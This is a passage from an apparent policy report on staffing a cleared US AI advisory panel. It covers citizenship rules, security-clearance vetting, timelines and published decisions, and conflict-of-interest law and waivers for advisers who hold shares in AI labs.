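As a rough estimate, 30% to 56% of researchers are not citizens. This is the share born abroad multiplied by the fraction of those who haven't naturalised. The low figure assumes that 60% were born abroad, ten points below CSET's figure to allow for Americans who studied overseas. It also assumes that half of the foreign-born have naturalised, roughly the rate among all immigrants to the United States. The high figure keeps CSET's 70% and assumes that only one in five has naturalised, because the field is young and many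 people arrived recently. If 65% were born abroad and a third of them have naturalised, the estimate is 43%.

The doctorate figures allow a separate check on younger researchers. If foreign nationals earn 55% of the relevant US doctorates, 80% of them stay, and all the American graduates stay too, every 100 doctorates add 44 foreign nationals and 45 Americans to the workforce, so about half of the newly trained researchers are not citizens. Including older researchers would lower that share, and including people whom labs hire directly from abroad would raise it. For comparison with the assumed 80%, the Institute for Progress reports that 87% of computer science PhDs in 2017 intended to stay, and that at least 65% of each year's foreign STEM graduates since 2000 have done so.

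The September 2025 head count listed 60 technical safety staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. This estimate leaves out the 30 at Google DeepMind because it is based in London. If safety staff resemble the wider field, 18 to 34 of the 60 are not citizens, leaving 26 to 42 who are. An agency setting up one AI panel could find enough citizens, at least before it applied the other tests, but the citizenship rule might well exclude the particular person it wanted.

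### How long naturalisation takes

An immigrant can usually apply for citizenship after five years as a permanent resident, or three if married to a citizen. Getting permanent residence (a green card) often takes longer. A student who comes for a PhD might spend six years on a student visa and two or three more on temporary work permission before getting a green card. Five years of residence and some months for the citizenship application bring the total to about 14 years, so a student who began in autumn 2026 would become a citizen in about 2040. An established researcher hired from abroad might take eight years if the lab sponsored a green card immediately.

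People born in India or China often wait much longer for green cards, because the law limits how many can go to natives of any one country each year. They make up about a third of elite AI researchers, according to Kraus, who adds that even buyers of the administration's proposed $1 million "Gold Card" might wait years. The Institute for Progress warns that the queues are growing.

The citizenship rule is hardest on younger researchers, who often train and test the newest models. Most former foreign students who are now citizens must have arrived before about 2013. So the members of a citizens-only panel would probably be older, and more often born in the United States, than the lab teams whose work they review.

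### Foreign birth is no bar

A naturalised citizen satisfies the citizenship rule. The executive order forbids discrimination by national origin in granting access to classified information, and contractors can accept a naturalisation certificate as proof of citizenship, just as they can a birth certificate. A second nationality need not disqualify someone either. The Department of Energy tells its security staff to identify dual citizens, but it does not treat dual citizenship alone as a counterintelligence warning sign.

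JASON has had naturalised members from its early years. The physicist Freeman Dyson was born in England and became a US citizen in 1957. Walter Munk, an oceanographer born in Vienna, became one in 1939, a year after Nazi Germany annexed Austria. Both advised the government through JASON for decades. Their cases show that foreign birth, even in a country under hostile rule, has not kept people out of the group. But both were eminent scientists from another era, so their cases don't show how easily a naturalised researcher from China would get a clearance today.

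The defence industry also relies heavily on immigrants. Half of its science and engineering workers with advanced degrees were born abroad, compared with 34% of such workers elsewhere, according to figures the National Academies took from an earlier Institute for Progress report. Many of those jobs need no clearance, so the foreign-born share of cleared workers may be lower, but an industry that excluded the foreign-born from sensitive work would have trouble employing so many.

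Candidate A, the naturalised citizen from China who works at a frontier lab, therefore passes this test. China doesn't recognise dual nationality, and its law strips citizenship from people who settle abroad and take another country's, so A is unlikely to be a Chinese national under either country's rules. Any relatives in China would come up in the clearance investigation. The rules on foreign relatives have also loosened. Until 2008, someone with non-citizens in their immediate family could get SCI access only if there was a "compelling need", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Directive Eases Clearance Restrictions on Foreign Ties* (2008).

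### The export restriction of June 2026

Lab staff don't need clearances to work on commercial models, so most labs have been free to employ foreign researchers on their most advanced systems. In June 2026 the government showed that it could interrupt this arrangement very quickly.

Under US export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Green-card holders are not "foreign persons" for this purpose, although they can't hold clearances. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person anywhere. Just Security reports that Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign-person employees. The Commerce Department lifted the restriction on 30 June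 after a national-security review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic then began restoring access.

Nobody would have lost much expertise in eighteen days without two models. But the reversal covered only those models, and the department could impose the same requirement on another lab's next release. According to a report in The Information that Just Security cites, some officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models altogether, but dropped the idea from the June executive order after the industry objected.

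Such a ban would eventually shrink the supply of cleared advisers too. A foreign researcher who joins a lab today may become a citizen in eight years, having worked with frontier models throughout. If the government kept that researcher away from the models until naturalisation, the new citizen would lack the experience that makes such researchers worth recruiting. American-born staff would fill some of the jobs, but probably not all.

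### Whether the rule is too strict

There are good reasons to keep foreign nationals out of the most secret work. A citizen of another country may owe it legal duties, and China's intelligence law obliges Chinese citizens to support the state's intelligence work. US investigators often can't check what someone did in a country whose authorities won't cooperate. A foreign national can also go home, beyond the reach of American courts. The National Academies add that the people best able to help American science are also those a hostile government would most want to recruit or coerce. An adviser on a cleared AI panel might see the government's classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and hear which of its systems had failed, so one bad appointment could do a lot of damage.

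In the defence bill for fiscal year 2026, Congress barred nationals of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia from the non-public parts of Energy Department sites, The Washington Times (2025) reported when the bill passed the Senate. Candidate A, as an American, could still enter those areas.

Critics of nationality rules reply that citizenship is a crude measure of loyalty. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who did enormous damage by spying for Moscow, were both born in the United States. Their cases are limited evidence for the critics' claim, because nearly everyone with a clearance is a citizen, so nearly every cleared spy will be one too. But they do show that a citizenship requirement can't replace investigating people.

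Just Security argues that decisions should depend on a person's conduct and contacts. It cites a provision of the arms export rules that lets a foreign organisation share some defence technology with employees of other nationalities if it screens them for things like regular travel to certain countries, business ties there or continuing contact with those countries' agents. However, the same rules include a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security is also writing about jobs at AI labs, which would lose a large part of their workforce if they excluded foreigners. An advisory panel might need only a dozen people, and an agency can look for them among citizens.

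Kraus argues that only a tiny fraction of Chinese researchers might steal secrets, and that China is already so close behind in AI that it has little to gain from copying American methods. The second point may be right about training techniques, but it doesn't apply to a classified panel, because how the NSA uses a model, or how its defences fail, would be valuable to China however good Chinese models became.

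The government can use foreign scientists on defence work without clearing them, though this would not put them on a cleared panel. Congress reserves 100 visas for researchers on certain cooperative projects with the Pentagon, and the Institute for Progress reports that the Pentagon uses only about 30% of them. The institute also suggests that the Pentagon recruit from Chinese AI labs, much as the United States recruited German rocket scientists after the Second World War.

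The citizenship rule seems worth its drawbacks for a standing panel that works at TS/SCI. The case for loosening it is stronger at the Secret level and for citizens of close allies. In those cases, the main obstacle is the requirement to show that no citizen is available, which does little to protect secrets.

That requirement would be an obstacle for Candidate C, the Canadian who left a frontier lab for a nonprofit. Much else is in C's favour. The United States shares a great deal of classified information with Canada, and the Canadian authorities would probably help investigators cover the last ten years of C's life. MITRE could take C on as a consultant and apply for an LAA, perhaps for a study of models on a Secret network. But the agency would have to explain why it couldn't use a citizen, and both B and D are citizens. It might argue that B has never worked at a lab, but D left one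 more recently than C did. The agency would have to argue that D's shares create a conflict of interest, and it isn't obvious that such a conflict makes a citizen unavailable. If the agency succeeded, C could work only on that one Secret project. To take a seat on the panel, C would have to become an American citizen, which would normally take at least five years after C received a green card.

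## How a clearance is investigated and decided, and how long it takes

A citizen with the right expertise still needs a clearance. In 2026 an initial Top Secret case for a contractor's employee took about eight months on average. A candidate with parents in China could expect a longer wait and might well be refused.

### From a sponsor's request to continuous vetting

People cannot apply for a clearance on their own. A sponsor that needs them for classified work has to request it. The sponsor would be the Pentagon for a STIB member and an agency working through MITRE for a JASON member.

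The candidate then completes Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts and travel, finances and drug use. The form typically takes 3 to 10 days to complete, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. A new questionnaire began to replace it in early 2026, according to the January to March *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across the government. Investigators sent back 3.4% of submissions that quarter, and rejected cases take an average of 12.5 days to resolve. An honest mistake only delays the case, but deliberately omitting a fact can itself be a reason for refusal, even if the fact would have done little harm.

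The next step is the background investigation. DCSA does about 95% of these for the government. Investigators run credit and record checks and confirm the candidate's jobs, education and addresses. They interview the candidate, as well as friends, neighbours, supervisors and colleagues.

Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph test and a medical or psychological examination, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*. The polygraph examiner may ask about crime, drugs, espionage and false answers on security forms. Refusing a required test normally ends the application. Officials cannot deny a clearance because of a bad polygraph result unless they have other significant information against the candidate.

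Adjudicators then weigh the file and grant or deny eligibility. Top Secret eligibility alone doesn't give access to intelligence compartments or special access programs, because the officials who control them approve people separately. Congress has also barred some people from this material and from nuclear weapons data unless an agency grants a waiver. The bars apply to anyone who was sentenced to more than a year in prison and served at least a year, was dishonourably discharged from the armed forces, or has been declared mentally incompetent by a court. They are likely to affect few AI researchers.

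Vetting continues after a clearance is granted. Clearance holders used to be reinvestigated about every five years. Now computers continuously check government and public records and alert security staff to anything worrying, such as an arrest. An unresolved alert can delay a move to a special access program, and contractors' representatives have complained that DCSA gives them no reliable timetable for resolving one.

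### The guidelines most likely to trouble AI researchers

*National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), commonly called SEAD 4, sets out the 13 guidelines that adjudicators at every agency apply. The Director of National Intelligence issued it as Security Executive Agent. The Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017) applies the same guidelines to nuclear information.

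Adjudicators must consider a person's whole life, good and bad. One serious concern can be enough to refuse a clearance. But officials can approve someone with conditions, such as extra monitoring or limits on access, and they can waive a concern when the benefit of clearing the person clearly outweighs the risk.

Five of the 13 guidelines seem most relevant to AI researchers.

| Guideline | The concern | What can mitigate it |
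|---|---|---|
| Foreign influence | Relatives, associates or investments abroad could divide a person's loyalty or expose them to pressure | The relationship and the country make a forced choice unlikely; the person has deep, longstanding ties to the United States; contact is casual and infrequent; the foreign investment is small or routine |
| Foreign preference | The person acts as if they put another country first, for example by taking a post in its government | A second citizenship comes only from the person's parents; the country poses a low risk; the person is willing to renounce a citizenship that conflicts with US interests |
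| Outside activities | Other work, paid or unpaid, conflicts with security duties and makes a leak more likely | A security office finds no conflict; the person gives up the work on learning of one |
| Finances | Debt, unpaid tax or unexplained wealth suggests poor judgement or illegal income | The wealth has a legal source; the trouble was beyond the person's control and they acted responsibly; the person is repaying the debt or has an arrangement with the tax authority |
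| Drug use | Illegal use may impair judgement and suggests that the person ignores rules | The use was long ago or infrequent; the person has stopped and signs a statement accepting that any future use is grounds for losing the clearance |

The guideline on outside activities, which may surprise researchers most, covers work for any foreign organisation and for any American one that analyses, discusses or publishes material on intelligence, defence, foreign affairs or protected technology. A fellowship at a think tank such as CNAS would count, and so might a job at an AI safety nonprofit. Candidates could probably keep many of these ties, because a security office can decide that they pose no conflict. Work for a foreign government needs more care. A candidate who advises the UK's AI Security Institute would have to declare the role and might have to give it up.

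Wealth from shares in an AI lab should cause little trouble at this stage if the candidate can show where it came from. An unpaid tax bill on the shares would cause more. Even with a clearance, conflict-of-interest law may keep the candidate from advising on AI while they own the shares.

Marijuana is a more likely obstacle. California, where several frontier labs are based, lets adults use it, but federal law generally does not. No agency may grant or renew a clearance for a current unlawful user, and officials can't waive this bar. The federal government moved medical marijuana to a less restrictive legal category in 2026, but clearance applicants and holders still may not use it, as Arnold & Porter's *Any Re-Leaf for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants* (2026) explains.

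A researcher who has stopped using drugs, admits past use on the form and promises not to start again has a reasonable chance of getting a clearance. In a 2026 decision, the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, where contractors' staff can contest a refusal, described earlier recreational use as relevant "but not determinative".

### Published decisions on foreign relatives and colleagues

Foreign influence is probably the hardest guideline for AI researchers to meet, because so many of them have family in China. *ISCR Case No. 25-01093* (Harvey, 2026) gives an idea of what they face. The administrative judge had to decide whether to clear a 44-year-old mechanical engineer who came from China as a student in 2006, earned an American PhD and became a US citizen in 2022. His wife and three daughters are also citizens, and his manager called him one of the company's top employees.

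The engineer's parents still live in China. His mother used to work at the front desk of a local hospital. His father, a former clerk in a government agency, retired in 2007 because of a disability and has since been in poor health after a stroke. The engineer was in touch with them once or twice a week, mostly about health, food and family, and nobody accused him of disloyalty.

Harvey refused the clearance. An applicant with relatives in a hostile country has a "very heavy burden" to show that those relatives pose no risk, and the Chinese government might pressure the engineer, for instance by stopping his parents' pensions. His wife's parents, also Chinese citizens, did not count against him because they had moved to the United States and become permanent residents.

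The parents' obscurity didn't help, even though it meant the Chinese authorities might never have noticed them. Calling home less often doesn't help much either. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 24-02470* (2026), an applicant's wife had cut back contact with her parents to improve his chances, and the Appeal Board held that this motive undermined any credit for the change.

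An AI researcher could expect at least as much suspicion as a mechanical engineer. The government's lawyer gave Harvey background facts on China that included Beijing's ambition to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030.

Foreign ties can still block a clearance for someone who was born in the United States and whose parents live in a friendlier place. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 22-02603* (2026), a judge had cleared an American-born employee of a defence contractor, a man in his mid-twenties who grew up in Taiwan, where his parents still live. The Appeal Board reversed the decision. He had gone back in 2023 for compulsory military service and had few ties to the United States apart from his job and a sister in New York. The Board wrote that his conduct and character were not at issue. A longer American career might have helped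 him, though it wasn't enough for the engineer in Harvey's case.

Foreign colleagues seem to matter less than foreign parents in clearance decisions. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00122*, Hale (2026) cleared a Spanish-born professor at a leading American technology university, the sort of person an advisory panel might recruit. The professor had co-owned two American companies with former doctoral students from China and had agreed to advise several Spanish companies and public research bodies.

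By the time Hale decided, most of these ties had weakened or ended. One former student had left the shared company, and the other had cut the professor's stake in the second company from 30% to 5%. The professor had resigned from two Spanish advisory boards within two weeks of his hearing. Hale contrasted him with the applicant in the Taiwan case, who had family living where someone could pressure them.

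Two further decisions from 2026 went against the applicants. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00963* (Harvey, 2026), the applicant had ties to Russia, and the Appeal Board upheld the refusal in June. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00962* (Harvey, 2026), the applicant overcame a concern about foreign preference but not one about foreign influence. Someone who applies for a higher clearance can also lose the one they have. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers, reported on a woman with a Secret clearance who applied for Top Secret, was refused, and lost her Secret clearance as well, over foreign influence.

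These cases show the standard that judges apply, and someone who regularly talks to parents in China will find it very hard to meet. They can't show how often people with relatives in China succeed, because they involve only contractors' staff who contested a refusal. A researcher whom DCSA cleared without objection leaves no published decision, and intelligence agencies decide many of their own cases. A denial rate for applicants with close family in China would be far more useful, but none appears to be public. The Performance Accountability Council's two reports for January to June 2026 don't give even a general denial rate, although they count pending cases and days in detail.

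### How long it takes in 2026

ClearanceJobs has published DCSA's latest averages for contractors' staff seeking a first clearance, in days.

| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 20 | 21 |
| Investigation | 97 | 59 |
| Adjudication | 126 | 117 |
| Total | 243 | 197 |

These figures fit a JASON member, who would work through a contractor, better than a STIB member, who would be a federal appointee. At both levels adjudication takes longer than the investigation, so quicker background checks can shorten only part of the wait. In June an official told Defense One that DCSA was using AI to make small decisions and pass them up to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). Particular checks may well have gone from months to hours, but the average Top Secret investigation for a contractor's employee still took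 more than three months.

Older figures show much shorter times, partly because the government used to average only the fastest 90% of cases, a measure that Congress set in 2004. DCSA's new figures include every case. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) for April to June still used the old measure, reporting 60 days for Top Secret investigations.

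The 60-day and 97-day figures could both be right. If nine investigations take 60 days each and a tenth takes 430, the fastest nine average 60 days and all ten average 97. The real cases may not follow this pattern, since the 60-day figure covers DCSA's investigations for the whole government and the 97-day figure covers only contractors. But the old measure left out the slowest tenth, which probably included many people with complicated foreign ties. Anyone planning an AI panel around the old figures would have underestimated how long investigations take for the candidates the panel was most likely to want.

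Many of the old figures were also inaccurate by their own definition. GAO examined 305 statistics that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence used to oversee the system, covering seven agencies in one quarter of fiscal year 2024. It found that 63% were inaccurate or incomplete. Of the 42 statistics on processing times, 36 were inaccurate.

Most of the timing errors came from one mistake in how DCSA excluded slow cases. It should have removed the slowest tenth once, by total time, and then averaged each stage for the remaining cases. But it also removed the slowest cases within each stage, so a case that took a long time in adjudication could drop out of the adjudication average even if its total time was acceptable. This made the process look faster than it was from 2020 to 2024. At the General Services Administration, for example, the reported average for initiation was 28 days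 when it should have been 36.

DCSA has since corrected the method, and this error can't affect an average of all cases. GAO's findings therefore don't justify rejecting the 243-day figure, but they are a reason to treat it as approximate. GAO also found that official timing began only when the candidate submitted the form, which left out up to 15 days spent filling it in and correcting it. The government planned to start counting that time in fiscal year 2026, but it is unclear whether the 20 days for initiation include it.

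At the 243-day average, a candidate who submitted the form on 6 December 2026 would get a clearance on about 6 August 2027, too late for most of a summer study such as JASON's. To be ready by mid-June, the candidate would need to submit it by mid-October 2026. Some candidates will wait less time, because a few very slow cases pull the average up, and a simple case may finish well before August.

A contested case takes far longer. In the four decisions by Harvey and Hale, applicants waited between 18 and 35 months from application to decision. At that pace, the December candidate would get a decision between June 2028 and October 2029. By then, an adviser recruited for knowledge of today's models would be out of date unless they had kept working in the field.

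Waits could easily lengthen in 2027. DCSA had about 101,000 investigations open at the end of March 2026 and expected the number to fall below 100,000 by the end of September. Instead, the count had passed 152,000 by the April-to-June quarter, partly because alerts from continuous vetting needed follow-up. The government's target for a Top Secret case is 75 days from start to finish, less than a third of the contractor average. A Pentagon report in June listed backlogged clearances among the problems hampering defence research (Peck, 2026, *The Pentagon’s research infrastructure is ‘deteriorating,’ study finds*).

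### Interim access and existing clearances

An agency that needs someone quickly can request interim access while the investigation continues. The executive order that sets the citizenship rule allows temporary eligibility, and under the rules for contractors, a person with interim Top Secret eligibility can see Top Secret information. But the officials who control compartments and special access programs decide for themselves whether to accept an interim clearance, so a new panel member might be able to read some of the background papers but be excluded from important discussions.

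The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of people going through vetting can start work on a preliminary decision. The estimate is of limited use here because it covers many kinds of government job, only about half of agencies supplied data, and people who start work may not yet have access to classified information. Preliminary decisions also rely on such things as a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick checks, and a form that lists parents in China would probably not count as clean.

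Recruiting someone who already has a clearance is much faster. From April to June 2026, transfers within the Department of War to a job at the same or a lower level took about two days. Comparable figures for moves between departments don't exist yet. The U.S. Intelligence Community warns applicants that an existing clearance may not speed up its own process, which takes 9 to 12 months on average. Former clearance holders may also have an advantage, but under the current reforms anyone who has been away from government for more than five years goes through initial vetting again.

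The AI experts most likely to have clearances already are lab employees who support classified contracts, such as the researchers OpenAI promised to the Pentagon. An agency could probably complete the security steps for adding one of them to a panel within weeks, but they would still have a conflict of interest.

### Duties that come with a clearance

Clearance holders must report to the government parts of their lives that most researchers consider private. They need approval before personal trips abroad and must report close and continuing relationships with foreign nationals. At the Top Secret level, they must also report assets such as foreign bank accounts and property. Under the Security Executive Agent's guidelines, people can lose their clearance for failing to report a foreign association, while prompt reporting counts in their favour.

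These rules would burden an AI researcher more than a typical defence engineer. Major AI conferences are often held abroad, and a large share of the people at any American lab are foreign nationals. A researcher wouldn't have to report merely working alongside a Canadian, but might have to report a close friendship with one. The professor whom Hale cleared travelled to Europe at least three times a year and regularly to Taiwan, so he would have a lot of paperwork.

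People with access to SCI agree to submit any writing that might draw on it for government review before showing it to anyone without clearance, and this obligation lasts for life. A panel member who has studied the NSA's classified benchmark and later writes a paper on testing models for hacking skills would be wise to submit it, even if every idea in it came from public work. A paper on an unrelated question in interpretability would usually need no review. But the member has to judge which papers are related, and after a few years it can be hard to remember whether an idea came from a public source or a classified one.

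Control over publication was a common worry in CSET's 2019 survey, and some researchers will refuse to serve because of it. It would be a smaller change for lab employees, who often need their employer's permission to publish anyway, than for professors, who are used to publishing what they like. A month's delay also matters more in AI than in most sciences, because someone else may well publish the same result in the meantime.

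### Candidates A, B and D

B, the US-born professor, probably has the simplest case, but may have Chinese doctoral students, co-authors in several countries and an honorary post at a foreign institute. Hale's decision suggests that the post might be a problem but the students need not be. The Spanish-born professor did not resign from his boards until almost three years after he applied, so B would do better to ask at the start which roles to give up. If nothing else comes up, B could expect a clearance by about August 2027.

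D, who recently left a frontier lab, should clear about as quickly. D's shares have a legal source, and any past drug use is probably manageable if D has stopped and is honest about it. The wait matters more for D than for B, because D's inside knowledge would be most of a year old by August 2027. An interim clearance would help, as would an existing clearance if D had worked on classified contracts at the lab.

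A's chances depend mostly on where A's family lives. If A's parents are in China and A talks to them every week, a refusal is likely, even if A has lived in the United States for many years and colleagues think highly of A. If the parents have settled in the United States, as the engineer's in-laws did, A's prospects are much better. An agency that badly wanted A could also seek a waiver or conditional approval, but it would have to argue that A's expertise clearly outweighed the risk, and that argument would be weaker because B and D are available.

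A would at least lose less than D during a long wait, because A still works at a lab and would keep learning about new models.

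## How conflict-of-interest law treats lab employees and shareholders

Conflict-of-interest law restricts federal advisers who work at a frontier lab or own shares in one. Owning shares usually causes more problems than the job does. Even with a clearance, an adviser may be unable to work on the questions an agency most wants answered.

### What section 208 forbids

The main law is section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 1962. It bars executive-branch officials from taking part personally and substantially in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. The ban covers special government employees (United States Code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, 2009), so it applies to STIB's outside members even though they are unpaid. Breaking it is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the breach was wilful.

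Advising, investigating and recommending all count as taking part, and a single important step can be enough. Peripheral help doesn't count. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Government Ethics* (2021), which interprets section 208, gives the example of a personnel specialist who owns $20,000 of shares in a company under investigation. She may still tell the investigators how many people they can hire. A panel member who helped write a finding on whether a lab's model was safe to deploy would be taking part, even if the agency later ignored the finding.

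A particular matter is one that focuses on the interests of specific people or companies, or of a distinct class of them. A contract is a particular matter, and so is a regulation that applies only to meat-packing companies, but health and safety rules for every employer in the country are not. A discussion can become a particular matter as it gets more concrete. Officials who debate how the United States should respond to the invasion of an ally are discussing broad policy, but if they start discussing whether to close a specific oil pipeline near the fighting, section 208 applies.

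The matter must also have a direct and predictable effect on the financial interest. The causal link must be close and the possibility of gain or loss must be real, but the amount doesn't matter. For example, an environmental official with a fixed pension from a waste company may check whether that company obeys the rules, as long as the official's actions are unlikely to affect the pension. Shares are treated more strictly because the Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which writes the regulations, treats a company's interests and its shareholders' interests as the same, according to FEDweek, a news site for federal employees. An official who owns shares therefore can't justify taking part by arguing that a contract is too small to move the share price.

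The law also counts the interests of the adviser's spouse, minor children and general partners, of any organisation the adviser works for or helps to run, and of anyone with whom the adviser is negotiating for a job. The list does not include parents, adult children or former employers. Candidate B, the professor with no lab ties, would have a conflict if B's spouse owned lab shares, and could also have one through B's university. In one of the regulation's examples, a company pays a university to help develop a kidney dialysis device. A researcher from that university may sit on a committee that evaluates the company's heart device, but not on one that evaluates the dialysis device. Before advising on a model, B would therefore need to check whether the university was testing it under contract.

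Officials who serve only briefly can still be convicted over a conflict of interest. Courtney Stadd, a temporary senior official at NASA in 2005, steered earmarked funds to a university that was paying him as a consultant. An appeals court upheld his conviction, finding ample evidence that dividing up the money was a particular matter and that Stadd knew he had an interest in it (Justia, *USA v. Courtney Stadd*, 2011). Such cases are rare. By August, TRAC Reports, which tracks federal prosecutions, had counted two under section 208 in fiscal year 2026. But the law probably keeps far more people off panels than are ever prosecuted under it, because an ethics official who reviews a candidate's holdings is likely to stop a conflict long before it reaches a prosecutor.

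### Exemptions for small shareholdings

The law allows exemptions for interests that are "too remote or too inconsequential" to affect someone's work (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations). The exemptions most relevant to an AI panel depend on whether a matter involves specific parties, a whole class of companies, or neither.

| Kind of matter | Example | Listed shares an adviser may own | Whether a lab job alone disqualifies a committee member |
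|---|---|---|---|
| Specific parties | Choosing between two labs' models for a contract | Up to $15,000 in the parties, and $25,000 in all affected companies | Yes, if the matter affects the employer |
| A class of companies | Testing rules for all frontier developers | Up to $25,000 in any one company, and $50,000 in all affected companies | No, unless the effect on the employer is distinct |
| Broad policy | A survey of loss-of-control risks | Any amount, because section 208 doesn't apply | No |

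The limits apply to the combined holdings of the adviser, the adviser's spouse and their minor children. These limits last changed in 2002, and the Office of Government Ethics' *Public Participation Opportunities* lists no later rule changing them.

The limits are tiny compared with lab pay. Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading in November 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At that price, an adviser on a contract involving Anthropic could own about 150 shares, and an adviser on rules for the whole industry could own about 250.

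Rising prices can also push an adviser over a limit. A holding of 170 Anthropic shares would have been worth about $14,100 at the offering price and about $16,500 by the end of the first day. An adviser who learns that a holding has passed the limit must stop work on the matter, sell the excess or get a waiver. The regulation suggests leaving a standing order with a broker to sell whenever the value passes $15,000.

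An adviser can own any amount of a diversified mutual fund, even one that holds lab shares, so B's retirement savings are unlikely to be a problem. A holding in a fund that concentrates on technology companies is exempt only up to $50,000 when the matter affects that sector. Venture capital funds generally don't qualify as mutual funds, because the regulation's definition requires registration as an investment company. A professor who had put a little money into a friend's start-up fund could therefore have a conflict if the fund had invested in a lab.

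### Why shares in a private lab are harder

The exemptions for small shareholdings cover only publicly traded securities. A single share in a private lab can disqualify an adviser.

That mattered more a year ago, when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private. Google's and Meta's shares have traded publicly for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The regulation counts securities traded on Nasdaq as public, and Anthropic trades there (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). OpenAI still appears to be private.

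A private company's shares are also hard to value and sell. An employee usually has to wait for the company to arrange a sale or approve a buyer. Even a former employee willing to give up all their OpenAI shares might need the company's cooperation.

A listing doesn't remove every obstacle. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). An employee with $2 million in shares could have sold $200,000 of them and would still have had $1.8 million, 120 times the limit for a contract. Much of a researcher's equity may also be unvested, meaning that the researcher will receive it only by staying at the company. The researcher can't sell those shares yet, but the prospect of receiving them is still a financial interest in the company.

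### The exemption for outside jobs

Special government employees on federal advisory committees have their own exemption, which lets them work on matters that affect a class of companies including their employer. The Department of Health and Human Services describes it as the most significant exception available to them. In the regulation's example, a chemist at a drug company may help a committee develop standards for AIDS vaccine trials even though the company is developing such a vaccine.

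The exemption does not cover shares in the employer. In another example, an engineer at a big defence contractor sits on a Pentagon committee developing concepts for laser-guided missiles and owns $20,000 of the contractor's shares. The job alone would not disqualify the engineer from working on matters affecting the contractor, but the shares do, unless the engineer has a waiver or qualifies for one of the exemptions for small holdings. Almost every lab researcher is in a similar position, usually with far more money at stake.

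Even a lab employee without shares might not qualify for the exemption, because it doesn't apply if the matter would have a "special or distinct effect" on the employer. A related exemption, for people on leave from universities, illustrates that phrase with a programme of jet propulsion research grants that only two or three universities could realistically win. Only a few companies develop frontier models. A rule for all of them may well affect them as a class, but a rule for models above a certain level of cyber capability might apply to just one lab when the panel meets. An employee of that lab would then need a waiver to discuss it.

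### Two waivers with different tests

Under section 208(b)(1), the official who appoints an adviser can waive the bar after finding that the adviser's financial interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of their work. Any federal employee can receive this waiver. The official may consider the holding's value, its share of the person's wealth, how much the matter could change that value, and how much discretion the person would have. The person's good character is not a ground for a waiver.

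The waiver under paragraph (b)(3) is only for special government employees on federal advisory committees. To grant it, the official must certify that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential for a conflict. The official may consider how unusual the person's qualifications are and how hard it would be to find someone similarly qualified without a conflict.

Paragraph (b)(3) suits frontier AI better. An agency that wants someone with $2 million in lab shares can argue that few people have trained recent models and that nearly all of them own shares. It doesn't have to claim that $2 million is a minor interest. The argument is weaker for alignment researchers, because most of those included in the September 2025 head count work outside the frontier labs.

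The official must put either waiver in writing before the adviser starts work on the matter, consult OGE when practicable, and send OGE a copy of the waiver. The public can request the waiver from the agency, which may withhold parts of it, presumably including any classified detail about the study.

### Recusal, sale and tax

The simplest alternative to a waiver is recusal, which means staying out of the matter. It usually needs no special paperwork, and it works well when a member's conflicts involve only a small part of the panel's business. A member of a general science board who owned Google shares might miss one session in ten. The same person might miss most sessions of an AI panel, and the chair would still have to find others to do the work.

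An adviser can also sell the shares. They then no longer disqualify the adviser, who can start work on the matter immediately. Giving the shares away works too, as long as the recipient isn't someone whose interests count as the adviser's own, such as a spouse or minor child. The current standards of conduct in the eCFR list a blind trust among the remedies, but the adviser knows which shares went into it, so the conflict lasts until the trustee sells them.

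Selling shares can lead to a large tax bill. If an adviser's $2 million in shares cost almost nothing, federal tax on the gain could be as much as 23.8%, or $476,000, and a state such as California would tax it too. The adviser would probably have owed much of this eventually, but selling early means paying it sooner and missing any later rise in the share price.

Officials who must sell assets can defer the tax on the gain if they put the proceeds into government bonds or diversified funds. They need a certificate of divestiture from OGE before they sell. Section 1043 of the tax code excludes special government employees from this relief, so a researcher who took a permanent government job could defer the tax, but one who joined STIB for a few days a year could not.

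The people a panel wants would have little incentive to join if they had to sell their shares and pay the tax at once in return for travel costs. Congress could extend the deferral to members of advisory committees, perhaps only when an agency has ordered them to sell. The tax would still be due later, so the change would probably cost the Treasury little.

### One adviser and three questions

Suppose a special government employee owns $2 million of shares in a publicly traded lab, no longer works there, and has no other conflicts. An agency asks the employee for help with three pieces of work.

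The first is to compare that lab's model with a rival's before the agency awards a contract. Advising on the choice is personal and substantial participation, the contract is a particular matter with specific parties, and the lab would gain or lose directly from the decision. The shares are worth more than 130 times the $15,000 limit, so the adviser can't take part without a waiver. STIB's charter also forbids advice on individual procurements, so the agency would have to use another kind of adviser, such as an individual consultant. A consultant can't receive a (b)(3) waiver.

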